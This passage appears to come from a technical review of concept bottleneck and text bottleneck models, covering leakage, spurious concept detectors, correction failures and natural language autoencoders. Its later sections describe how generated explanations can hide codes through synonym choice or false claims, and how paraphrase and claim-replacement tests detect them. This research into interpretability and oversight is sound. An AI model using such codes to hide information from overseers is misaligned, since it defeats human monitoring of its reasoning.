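One cause of leakage is an incomplete list of concepts, because the encoder can improve predictions by putting the missing information into the values of the listed concepts. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from tumour biopsies. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for "tumour grade", which describes how aggressive the cells look. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend a treatment.

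To measure the effect, the researchers removed many of the concepts from five datasets. Heads trained on the true values of the remaining concepts were then right only 66% to 84% of the time, instead of almost always. Of 15 kinds of model, 14 leaked more when trained on the shortened lists than on the complete ones. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of this leakage may be useful, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) discusses this further.

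A head that is too simple for the task also causes leakage. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up. A model must predict from a photo of the two switches whether the lamp is on. Its concepts, "left switch up" and "right switch up", completely determine the answer. But a linear head adds a contribution from each switch, and no such sum can represent "one but not both". With true concept values, it can get at most three of the four switch combinations right.

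Joint training can solve this by distorting the concept values. Suppose the encoder gives these values and the head calculates left + right − 1.25, predicting "on" when the result is above zero:

| Switches | Values | Result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither up | 0.05 and 0.05 | −1.15 | off |
| One up | 0.95 and 0.45 | 0.15 | on |
| Both up | 0.55 and 0.55 | −0.15 | off |

Every value rounds to the correct concept and every prediction is right. But a person who reads the head sees two equal positive weights and a threshold that one switch can't reach, and concludes that the lamp is on only when both switches are up. That rule is wrong in every position except "neither up". If the head served as a hypothesis in imitative generalisation, people would be judging the plausibility of a rule that the model does not follow, and their predictions from that rule would be far less accurate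 than the model's.

Parisini and colleagues tested whether an overly simple head causes leakage by adding non-linear terms to three artificial tasks while keeping the head linear. Given true concept values, the head reached only 69%, 81% and 86% accuracy, whereas it had been perfect on the linear versions. Leakage was higher in seven of the nine kinds of model they compared, and putting more weight on the concept loss generally did not make up for it. This is awkward because people choose linear heads to make models readable. An incomplete list of concepts and an overly simple head also raise leakage scores in similar ways, so a high score doesn't show which one caused it.

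Joint training with a low λ is a third cause, because it rewards changes to the concept values that help the answer. Raising λ reduced leakage in these experiments, but only to a minimum above zero. When λ was above about 10, training tended to put too little weight on the task, and either accuracy fell or leakage rose again. The form of the concept values sets the minimum. Probabilities between 0 and 1 leaked less than logits, which are unbounded scores, since a yes-or-no concept needs only one bit and any further precision can carry other information.

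### Attempts to remove leakage

The simplest remedy is to train the concept predictor and the head independently, and to round concept values to 0 or 1 before passing them to the head. This can reduce accuracy, as independent training did in the bird experiment by Koh and colleagues. Rounding also discards uncertainty. If a bird's wing is partly hidden, a value of 0.6 lets the head rely on other features, whereas a value rounded to 1 does not.

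In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed a way to recover some of this accuracy with hard concepts. Their encoder is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the concepts one at a time, using the earlier predictions to make the later ones. For example, a prediction that a bird has webbed feet can inform the prediction of its beak shape. The concepts are then more consistent with one another, and the model doesn't need in-between values to express how they are related. The design also adds a side channel from the input to the head for information that no concept covers. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that the side channel makes the model less interpretable, because part of the prediction bypasses the concepts.

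Almudévar and colleagues (ICLR 2026) instead keep the continuous values and add a training penalty for information that a value retains beyond its own concept. When the concepts are incomplete, this penalty works against accuracy because it removes information that the head needs and the concepts don't provide.

Moreau and colleagues made the concept-task score itself part of the training. Their leakage loss is the square of

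[I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y).

Because of the square, the loss penalises a value that carries too little information about the answer as well as one that carries too much. Gradient training also needs an estimate of mutual information that changes smoothly with the concept values. Counts of values in fixed ranges would jump whenever a value crossed into another range, so the researchers placed a small bell curve around each value and added the curves up to get a smooth estimate of how the values are distributed for each class.

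One test of the method used news articles with photos, which the model had to sort into sport, music, food and technology. One concept was "athletic performance". Early in training, its value was high for sport, as expected, but it also differed between food, music and technology articles, even though these differences had nothing to do with athletic performance. Later in training, as the concept error fell and the leakage loss took effect, the values for those three classes almost merged. Adding the leakage loss reduced the concept-task score from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Inter-concept leakage also fell, although the loss does not target it.

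The same researchers also replaced the linear head with one that passes each concept value through a learned curve and then adds the results. People can still read this head one curve at a time. The change reduced the concept-task score from 0.208 to 0.145 with almost no effect on accuracy. However, the new head still adds a separate contribution for each concept, so it could not represent the staircase rule either.

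The news task was easy, and the method lost more accuracy on a harder one. On photos of 15 bird species with matching descriptions, the full method reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for an independently trained model and 91.3% for a network without a bottleneck. With a larger underlying network, the accuracies were 85.3%, 72.3% and 95.8%, and the independent model had a lower concept-task score than the full method (0.025 against 0.045). Adding the leakage loss and the new head therefore did not always produce the least leakage, but it balanced leakage and accuracy better than independent training did.

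These scores also depend on what counts as the true concept. Moreau and colleagues had no human ratings of "athletic performance" for each article, so they used other models to measure how similar the text and photo were to the concept's name. If those similarity scores were higher for food than for music, the new model would learn that difference, and both the loss and the leakage score would count it as part of the concept.

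## Whether concept detectors follow their names when the data change

A concept value can be free of leakage and still measure the wrong thing. A concept's detector is the part of the encoder that produces its value. Suppose that in the training photos, every dog with a wolf-like face stands on snow and no other dog does. A detector named "wolf-like face" could then return 1 when there is snow and 0 when there isn't, and its value would match the human label on every training photo.

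On the training photos, this detector's value is always identical to the true concept, so every leakage score is zero. Using hard concepts doesn't help, because the value is already 0 or 1. The collar detector described earlier had a different fault. Its value gave the right answer about the collar but also revealed the breed.

Now suppose that half the dogs in the new photos have wolf-like faces, and that half of each group stand on snow and half on grass. The detector is right only about wolf-like dogs on snow and other dogs on grass, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing. The head still has the same weight on "wolf-like face", so a person reading the model sees the same sensible rule as before.

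### Which pixels affect a concept value

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image affects a chosen output. The simplest kind shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients gradually turns a baseline image, such as random noise, into the real image and adds up each pixel's effect along the way.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made saliency maps for bird models like those of Koh and colleagues. They used training photos on which both a joint and an independent model had predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps of both models covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg. They compare this to an earlier classifier that used snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves.

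The same paper also measures the other fault, extra information, on knee X-rays. The researchers trained models with only one of the ten knee concepts at a time. A head given the concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The independent models did about as well, with errors of 0.58 to 0.79. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, much lower than the true values allow, so their concept values must have carried extra information about the grade. Independent training avoided that problem on the knee X-rays, but it did not make the bird model's "leg colour" detector respond to legs.

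The bird labels may explain some of this. They describe the species and not the individual photo, so the rest of the body is often better evidence for the label than the leg.

Saliency maps are weak evidence, however. The researchers judged a small number of maps by eye, and they suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuitable for concept bottleneck models. Even a detector that follows its concept could produce a map that covers the whole bird, since the network may need to locate the wing before it can judge the wing's pattern.

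### Changing what should not matter

A more direct test is to change part of an image and measure the effect on the concept value. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) describes three tests of this kind. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that fully determines the concept, such as the tail for "tail colour". A detector respects locality if changes outside this region do not affect its value.

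The first test used simple drawings with one to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts recorded which shape was at each position. The researchers chose each shape independently, so the models could not use the shape at one position as a shortcut for predicting the shape at another. The researchers trained networks with three to seven layers, and all predicted every concept and every answer correctly.

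The researchers then left a concept's own shape untouched and searched for the change to the rest of the drawing that would most alter the concept's predicted value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the value changed by an average of at least 0.4 for every network and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. A change of 0.9 is enough to turn a confident "square" into a confident "not a square". This score, which the researchers call "locality leakage", measures sensitivity to irrelevant pixels rather than extra information in the value.

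This is a harsh test, because a search for the worst possible change can produce images that nobody would meet in practice. The researchers therefore repeated it with a penalty for straying far from the original drawing, and still found large changes unless the penalty was very strong. Training the networks to resist such changes left scores between 0.6 and 0.9. The results show that perfect concept accuracy is weak evidence of how a detector behaves on images unlike those in the training data, but they don't show that the detectors responded mainly to the wrong shape.

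The second test avoided artificial changes by comparing images within a dataset. For each concept, the researchers looked for images that had the same true concept value but received very different values from the detector. The differences were smaller when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. With half the available combinations, the score fell to 0.06 for drawings with eight shapes, and to 0.14 for bird photos and for photos of everyday scenes. This fits the husky example, where photos of wolf-like dogs on grass would make snow a worse guide to the label. But the researchers varied the number of combinations by removing training images, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data.

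In the third test, Raman and colleagues blacked out either the part of each photo that a concept describes or a part that belongs to another concept, and recorded the average change in the concept's value. If a detector follows its name, the value should change a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

| Photos | Model | Named part hidden | Another part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
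| Birds | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Everyday scenes | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For the birds, it made almost no difference which part was hidden. In one example, the model gave the same tail colour after a black patch covered the tail. The standard model did better on everyday scenes, where the concepts were whether objects such as bowls and spoons were present.

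The paper recommends the CEM and ProbCBM designs, partly because they scored lower than the standard model in the first test. The masking results for birds don't support this. Values from these two models changed less when an irrelevant part was hidden, but also when the relevant part was hidden, and a detector that didn't use the photo at all would score zero in both columns.

Correlations between concepts can explain how a detector predicts the colour of a hidden tail. Suppose 95% of the white-chested birds in a dataset have white tails, and 95% of the other birds don't. A "white tail" detector that responds only to the chest is then 95% accurate, and hiding the tail has no effect on it. Raman and colleagues prove more generally that a detector can predict a concept with low error from other concepts alone, if several of them are strongly correlated with it and at least one useful clue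 is usually present.

A detector can reasonably infer the colour of a hidden tail, as an experienced birdwatcher would, but it may wrongly predict the same colour when the tail is fully visible and has an unusual colour.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

Koh and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the husky example. They cut birds out of photos and pasted them onto pictures of places. In the training photos, each species had its own type of place, chosen at random. The black-billed cuckoo, for example, always appeared on a forest path. In the test photos, they shuffled the places, so the cuckoo appeared in a coffee shop. A model that had learned to identify the cuckoo by the forest path would get it wrong.

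The table compares the results with the same kinds of model trained and tested on the original photos.

| Model | Species error, original photos | Species error, changed backgrounds | Increase in points | Concept error, original photos | Concept error, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | 45.2 | – | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 28.3 | 3.1% | 6.9% |
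| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 25.3 | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 24.2 | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The ordinary network was the most accurate model on the original photos and the least accurate on the changed backgrounds. Between the two sets of photos, the increase in error was 37% to 46% smaller for the bottleneck models than for the ordinary network. But the bottleneck models misidentified about half of the birds on the changed backgrounds. The original photos are only a rough baseline, because a bird pasted onto a new picture may be harder to recognise whatever the background is.

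With 112 concepts, an error rate of 3.4% means about four wrong attributes per bird, and 7.2% means about eight. That can easily be enough to confuse two similar species.

Koh and colleagues attribute the benefit to species sharing attributes. Many species have black wings, so the training images for the "black wings" detector show them on many types of background, and no single background predicts them well. The researchers had kept only attributes found in at least ten species, so each one appeared on at least ten types of background. The husky example lacks this protection. If huskies are the only dogs with wolf-like faces, the training images for that concept's detector show such faces only on snow.

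Even in the bird experiment, the training data did not require any detector to respond to the bird. Each species had its own type of place and its own fixed list of attributes, so the background determined all 112 labels. A "black wings" detector could have reached perfect training accuracy by learning which places went with black-winged species. Learning a long list of places is presumably harder than learning what black wings look like, which would explain why the bottleneck helped. But this advantage depends on what is easy for networks to learn, the same kind of prior that imitative generalisation was supposed to replace. Koh and colleagues also warn that there is no reason to expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

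### What concept accuracy leaves open

Developers usually measure concept accuracy on photos set aside from the same collection as the training photos. Koh and colleagues note that if this collection is skewed, a model that has learned spurious correlations can still achieve high concept accuracy. The snow detector would get a perfect score on any number of new photos of wolf-like dogs standing on snow.

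A prior judgment is supposed to help with photos that differ from the training photos, such as those of huskies on lawns. Whether the model follows its stated rule on these photos depends on what its detector responds to. If a face detector and a snow detector would give the same values on every training photo, those photos can't show which one the model has. People could check the detector on some of the new photos, but that would add evidence that the detector's name and its accuracy on the training photos don't provide.

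Espinosa Zarlenga considers worries about such shortcuts legitimate but not specific to concept-based models, since other neural networks learn them too. The bird experiment supports him on this point, because the ordinary network's performance fell most when the background changed. But a mismatch causes an additional problem in a concept-based model, because a concept name can lead people to read it as a statement about faces, which they would not do with the weights of an ordinary network.

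### When corrections stop working

If a detector fails on unusual photos, a person can still correct its value. In a standard concept bottleneck model, correcting every concept replaces everything the head receives, so the photo no longer affects the answer. Designs that pass extra information to the head don't have this safeguard. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tests how well corrections work when the images change.

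The main test added noise to the photos by changing up to 10% of the colour values to the minimum or maximum. The figures below are for two models on the bird photos. The second is built on an existing network and has a side channel from that network to the answer.

| Model | Clean photos, no corrections | Noisy photos, no corrections | Clean photos, all concepts corrected | Noisy photos, all concepts corrected |
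|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| With side channel | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Noise severely reduced the accuracy of both models, but only the standard model recovered fully after the corrections. Its final accuracy was so high partly because the attribute labels were set by species, so a complete list of correct attributes nearly identifies the species. In the other model, the side channel still carried information from the noisy photo. The head had never received such information in training, and it made many mistakes even though every concept was correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning.

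Concept embedding models have the same weakness, even though they have no separate side channel. For each concept, they compute two vectors from the photo, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects the right vector, but noise in the photo has already distorted both.

The researchers' solution, MixCEM, also uses two vectors for each concept, but builds each of them from two parts. One part is the same for every photo, and the other depends on the photo and can carry information that the concepts lack. If p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, the vector is

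fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × photo-dependent part,

where H(p) is the entropy of the prediction in bits. When p is 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the photo-dependent part disappears. When p is 0.9, as with the bent coin, the entropy is about 0.47, so 53% of that part remains. When p is 0.99, about 92% remains. The idea is that unusual photos tend to make concept predictions less certain, so the model should pass on less of the extra information.

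To make the fixed parts useful without the photo-dependent ones, MixCEM adds a loss for answers predicted from the fixed parts and the true concepts alone. During training, it also drops photo-dependent parts at random so that the head learns to predict without them. After training, the researchers usually adjust the concept probabilities to better reflect the model's uncertainty, since an overconfident prediction would let too much extra information through.

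They compared each corrected model with an estimate of the best accuracy achievable from the corrected concepts alone. A model that scores below this estimate would be more accurate if it ignored the photo. On noisy images, MixCEM usually scored near or above the estimate, and it was the only design carrying extra information that did. The main exception was a set of everyday images with automatically generated concept labels. On clean images, MixCEM was at worst about two percentage points less accurate than the best concept-based design.

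Another test made a more natural change by replacing handwritten digits with photographed house numbers after training. The models had to judge whether eleven digits added up to more than a quarter of the largest possible total, with only five of the digits available as concepts. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than a concept embedding model's and 3 points higher than ProbCBM's. The 31-point gap may overstate MixCEM's advantage, because the researchers found it very difficult to get the concept embedding model to perform well on this task.

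Results were mixed on bird photos with changed backgrounds. When the models had only some of the bird concepts, MixCEM was more accurate than all the other designs. With the complete list of concepts and no corrections, the standard model and ProbCBM were both more accurate than MixCEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that these two designs are less able to exploit the background because they represent each concept the same way for every photo.

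MixCEM's use of uncertainty may also limit it, because noise makes a detector's predictions uncertain but a change of background may not. If the "wolf-like face" detector really responds to snow, it will give a husky on a lawn a probability near zero of having a wolf-like face. The entropy is then also close to zero, and nearly all of the photo-dependent information reaches the head. A person who notices the error can correct the concept, but that information remains. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can correct the concept if the photo has changed so much that even an expert can't recognise it.

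## Predicting from generated explanations

A concept bottleneck model can output values only for the properties in its list. When a husky's face is in shadow, the model still has to output a number for "wolf-like face" and cannot record the shadow. A text bottleneck replaces the list with free text. Its encoder is a model that writes about the input, and its head predicts the answer from that text alone. For the husky on the lawn, the text might be "A large, fluffy dog with pointed ears is lying on grass, with its face in shadow." A person who disagreed with this could change a few words and run the head again.

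This freedom makes the head harder to read. A linear head weights a fixed set of values, but texts differ in length and wording, so the head is usually another language model. A person can then read the text passed between the two networks, but not the networks themselves. Each text also describes only one photo and doesn't state the rule the head uses to tell breeds apart.

### Explaining before predicting

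Researchers built such models for sentences before they built them for photos. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, added written explanations to a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs and trained models on them to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the explain-then-predict design, one network writes an explanation for a pair, and another predicts the relation from the explanation alone.

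The explanations came from crowd workers who already knew the right answer. *NILE* (2020) describes how they highlighted words that could explain the answer and then used those words in a written explanation. For the pair "A man is playing the guitar on stage" and "A man is asleep", a worker might write "A man cannot play the guitar while asleep." A reader can tell from this explanation alone that the two sentences contradict each other. A network that learns to write such explanations has to infer the relation first, so little inference remains for the second network.

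The quality of the explanations is also hard to measure. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), automatic scoring is unreliable because people can phrase the same explanation in so many ways, so researchers compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

### Getting a gradient past the words

Joint training is harder with text than with concept values, because words can't change by small amounts. Suppose the writer gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "white" 0.4, and picks the more likely word. Raising 0.6 to 0.61 still produces "grey", so the task loss stays the same and provides no gradient for improving the writer.

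Developers can avoid the problem by not training the writer on the task loss. They can train it on human explanations instead, as with the sentence pairs, or use an existing captioning model unchanged.

Reinforcement learning can also train the writer. The writer produces several texts for the same input, each text receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring texts more likely. This works with whole words, but a single score for a whole text doesn't show which words raised or lowered it.

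A technique called Gumbel-softmax gives the head a blend of words during training. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each word's probability p, divides by a number τ called the temperature, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1:

shares = softmax((log p + noise) / τ).

Without the noise, a temperature of 1 gives a blend of 60% "grey" and 40% "white". A temperature of 0.1 gives 98% and 2%, which is close to a single word. Any change to the writer's weights changes the blend slightly, so the gradient can reach the writer. With the noise, a less likely word sometimes gets the largest share, so training also covers alternatives.

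A blend resembles a soft concept, since its exact shares can carry information that the words don't. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) examines a similar gap between words and numbers. Developers can train a prompt as a list of vectors instead of words and then look up the words nearest to those vectors. These words often seem irrelevant to the task. The paper hypothesizes that for any text, some trained prompt works almost as well as the best one and has that text as its nearest words. If so, the nearest words reveal very little about what the vectors do. A text bottleneck avoids this problem if its head receives only whole words after training.

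### Explanation Bottleneck Models

Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, used Gumbel-softmax to train a model to generate explanations for image classification. They started with BLIP, which was already trained to caption images, and added a head based on the language model BERT. They gradually lowered the Gumbel-softmax temperature during training. Once trained, the model generates explanations in ordinary words.

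When they trained the writer on the task loss alone, its text collapsed. For a photo of a lynx it repeated the word "when", and for a photo of a flycatcher it produced a row of twos. The photos came without human explanations, so the researchers had no correct texts to train on. Instead, they had a frozen copy of BLIP caption each photo, and penalised the writer for giving that caption a low probability. They call this explanation distillation. Training minimises

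task loss − λ × log p(frozen copy's caption | photo),

where λ was usually 0.1. The writer can still depart from the original caption where this helps classification. For the flycatcher, BLIP had mentioned only "a bird", whereas the trained writer described a small green and yellow one. For a California gull, the writer learned to mention the yellow beak.

In the main version, the head also receives image features through a side channel, so the results for that version don't show how accurate the head would be with text alone. Yamaguchi and Nishida also tested heads that receive only text, and replaced BLIP with LLaVA, a larger model that can write about images. The table shows accuracy on four photo datasets. The ordinary network is BLIP's image encoder, trained directly on each task.

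| Model | Aircraft | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77.9% | 83.5% | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| BLIP writer, text and image | 74.1% | 81.0% | 89.5% | 67.8% |
| BLIP writer, text only | 24.4% | 19.5% | 27.6% | 18.3% |
| LLaVA writer, text and image | 82.1% | 84.9% | 93.9% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA writer, text only | 68.6% | 82.3% | 86.7% | 73.7% |

When BLIP generated the explanations, the model nearly matched the ordinary network, but only because the head also received image features. Without those features, accuracy fell to between 18% and 28%. LLaVA's text was much more informative than BLIP's. Yamaguchi and Nishida's conclusion that a better text generator closes the gap holds for ImageNet, where image features added less than one point. For aircraft they still added 13 points, perhaps because similar types of plane are hard to tell apart in words. The comparison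 doesn't include an ordinary network built on LLaVA, so it is uncertain how much accuracy is lost by relying on LLaVA's text alone. But on aircraft and cars, the text-only LLaVA model was less accurate than an ordinary network built on the smaller BLIP.

To test whether the head uses the text, the researchers replaced the explanations of bird photos with random words. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 44.4%. With descriptions written by people, it was 82.2%. The researchers take these results as evidence that the explanation is a reliable account of the prediction. The head clearly depends on the text, but even with random words it used the image features to identify almost half the birds, out of 200 species. A person who read only the explanation would miss what the image features contributed to the prediction.

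The text can still be informative. For the flycatcher, the head's attention was highest on the phrase about the small green and yellow bird (0.39), followed by the leaves (0.32) and the wire fence (0.21). Attention is only a rough guide to what a network relies on, but someone who saw these scores could ask why a fence should matter for identifying the species.

### Caption Bottleneck Models

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) removed both the side channel and the joint training. Qwen3-VL, an existing model that can describe images, is kept frozen and writes five captions for each photo, or three for ImageNet, with varying degrees of randomness. The prompt lists attributes to describe, such as colour, shape and pattern, and discourages naming the object. A program then replaces any class name or broader group name that still appears with a general term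 such as "the object". The language model RoBERTa learns to predict the class from a caption, and the system averages its scores over each photo's captions.

Cagliyan and colleagues compared this system with other bottleneck models but not with ordinary networks. The table includes two of those models, PS-CBM and HybridCBM, which both use concepts. PS-CBM has a convolutional image network, and HybridCBM has a transformer, a newer type of network. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes.

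| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Food | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 96.4% | 81.1% | 76.9% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 73.9% |
| PS-CBM | 89.8% | 72.1% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 97.9% | 74.0% |
| HybridCBM | 97.9% | 86.2% | 84.3% | 92.6% | 99.2% | 83.7% |

The caption model did best on food and worst, relative to the others, on flowers. As a rough comparison, the ordinary networks that Yamaguchi and Nishida trained were more accurate than the caption model on birds (83.5% against 76.9%) but less accurate on ImageNet (65.2% against 73.9%). The ImageNet difference reflects the image models more than the bottleneck, because Qwen3-VL is much newer than BLIP.

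RoBERTa is too complex to read directly, so the researchers looked for the phrases that influence it. They deleted a phrase from a caption, measured how much the correct class's score fell, and grouped similar phrases into a list for each class. GPT-3.5 rated 92% of the phrases for birds as fitting their species. The lists show which phrases count towards a class, but not how RoBERTa combines them.

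The researchers also tested interventions on the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. When they added the most important phrase for the correct class to every caption, accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points on three collections. This shows that a person can change the head's predictions by editing the captions. But the phrase came from a list for the correct class rather than from the photo, so it worked partly as a hint about the answer.

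### How text can carry more than its plain meaning

Cagliyan and colleagues call their system a "leakage-free architecture by construction". Text can carry several kinds of hidden information, so whether this is true depends on which kinds the construction excludes.

A generated explanation can give the label away without naming it. "A dog bred to pull sleds" doesn't contain the word "husky", but a prediction head can predict the label from that phrase alone. A reader could mistake the phrase for a description of the photo, although nothing in the photo shows what the dog was bred for.

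An explanation's wording can also become a code. If the writer always uses "fluffy" for huskies and "furry" for other dogs, the two words mean the same to a person, but a trained head can predict the breed from them. Each choice between two synonyms can carry 1 bit, so ten choices allow 1,024 combinations, enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own. A false statement can also serve as a code, as when the writer mentions a red collar for every husky, whether or not the dog has one. Joint training can produce either kind of code because it rewards the writer for anything the head can learn to use.

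In other cases, the writer has already made the decision and the text only reports it. A model that recognises a husky by its overall appearance can go on to describe what huskies usually look like, and may mention a wolf-like face even if the face is in shadow. The words have their ordinary meaning for both the person and the head, so there is no hidden code, but the description is a result of the decision, not its basis. If snow made the writer mistake another dog for a husky, the text could still mention a wolf-like face and leave out the snow.

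### Testing the claim about captions

The censoring program in the caption model removes names, which are the most obvious giveaways. It matches strings, so it would remove "husky" but not "bred to pull sleds". The prompt specifies visible attributes, which makes such phrases less likely but still possible.

The strongest part of the claim is that the frozen writer blocks codes that arise from joint training, since the task loss never reaches it. But the head can still exploit accidental patterns in the writer's wording. Cagliyan and colleagues compare their method to independent training with hard concepts, in which the head learns from human labels. Their head learns from the writer's captions, so the method is closer to sequential training. In the digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, a head trained this way picked up information that nobody had trained the encoder to provide. If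 Qwen3-VL happens to write "fluffy" more often when there is snow, RoBERTa can learn to use that. Cagliyan and colleagues randomly dropped some words from the captions during training, which makes the head less dependent on any single word, but they report no test with paraphrased captions.

Nothing in the construction prevents Qwen3-VL from settling on a species first and then writing a description to fit it. It may recognise many of the species in the photos, and telling it not to write the name doesn't remove that information. One could test for this with the method of Raman and colleagues, by covering a bird's tail and checking whether the caption still describes the tail, but the paper doesn't report such a test. The construction therefore guarantees only that the head sees no pixels and that Qwen3-VL isn't rewarded for developing a code for the head, which is a narrower claim than "leakage-free".

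### Measuring giveaways

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to score explanations that accompany a model's answers. The score measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output, controlling for explanations that help only by revealing that output. They also trained models to write explanations that help an observer, with a penalty for revealing the answer, and found that this can improve the score.

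Their approach suits explanations that people read together with the input. In a text bottleneck, however, the head sees only the text, so the text must contain enough to predict the answer. An excellent description of a husky would reveal the breed to anyone who knows dogs. The important distinction is whether the text describes evidence or reports a conclusion, and we can't tell which from the fact that an observer can predict the answer.

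### Looking for codes in trained text

The most extensive tests for codes come from a related kind of system, the natural language autoencoder, which describes a language model's internal state in words. The model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, called an activation. One network, the writer, turns the activation into text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original activation. The text replaces the compressed list of numbers in an ordinary autoencoder, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. These systems reconstruct activations instead of predicting an answer, but their training gives the two networks the same incentive to develop a private language.

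Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such pairs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. They used reinforcement learning, so the text always consisted of real words. They scored the pairs by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions reproduced, where 0 is equivalent to always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Training both networks first on summaries written by another Claude model gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs began producing garbled text even as the score rose.

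To look for hidden codes in the finished systems, the researchers changed the wording of each text but kept its meaning, by shuffling its points, paraphrasing it or translating it into French. They then gave the new version to the reconstructor. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, though it should have become much worse if the information had been in the choice of words. The gap between the original and reworded texts also did not grow during training. Rewriting the text to remove contradictions or shortening it to a few sentences did more damage, but those changes also remove content. The researchers conclude that there was little evidence of hidden codes, though they expect that enough further training would eventually produce them.

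A paraphrase test can detect the code in "fluffy" and "furry", but it may miss the one in the red collar, because a good paraphrase of a false statement repeats the same falsehood. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a test that can find such codes. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes, made by filling the blanks in a template, so the truth of every claim was known. The test replaced each claim with a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse, which would show that the reconstructor depended on the claim.

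In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false claims. In one scenario, the writer made claims about a detail that the model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained it. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this writer's texts. The share of coded claims on which reconstruction depended fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while its dependence on true claims survived. The new reconstructor could read the plain meaning but had not learned the code. In this artificial setting, the codes developed even though training had begun with correct descriptions.

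Dingeto also examined a publicly released autoencoder for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they stayed accurate when the texts were paraphrased. But they depended detectably on only about 2% of the specific claims in the texts. The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. Still, a text with the right general topic could get the details wrong with little effect on the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something similar. Given a passage about a Korean dynasty, their system might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the topic did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims, evidently because a false detail can help a network by pointing to the right subject.

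More training does not reliably make the text better for people. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked several tests of what people could learn from the text. Scores on all of them improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the texts revealed less about how a model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written, although the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a writer could satisfy the training goal by copying the original passage, which would tell a reader nothing new. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also found that texts became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour while acquiring more unsupported details and writing defects. In the Claude systems, writing quality declined too, but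 the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

### Safeguards and their costs

Freezing the writer prevents it from developing a code with the head, but also prevents it from learning which details matter for the task. In Yamaguchi and Nishida's tests with text-only heads, training one version of LLaVA on the task instead of freezing it raised accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the collection. A prompt that lists useful attributes, like the one in the caption model, may recover part of this difference if someone knows which attributes to list.

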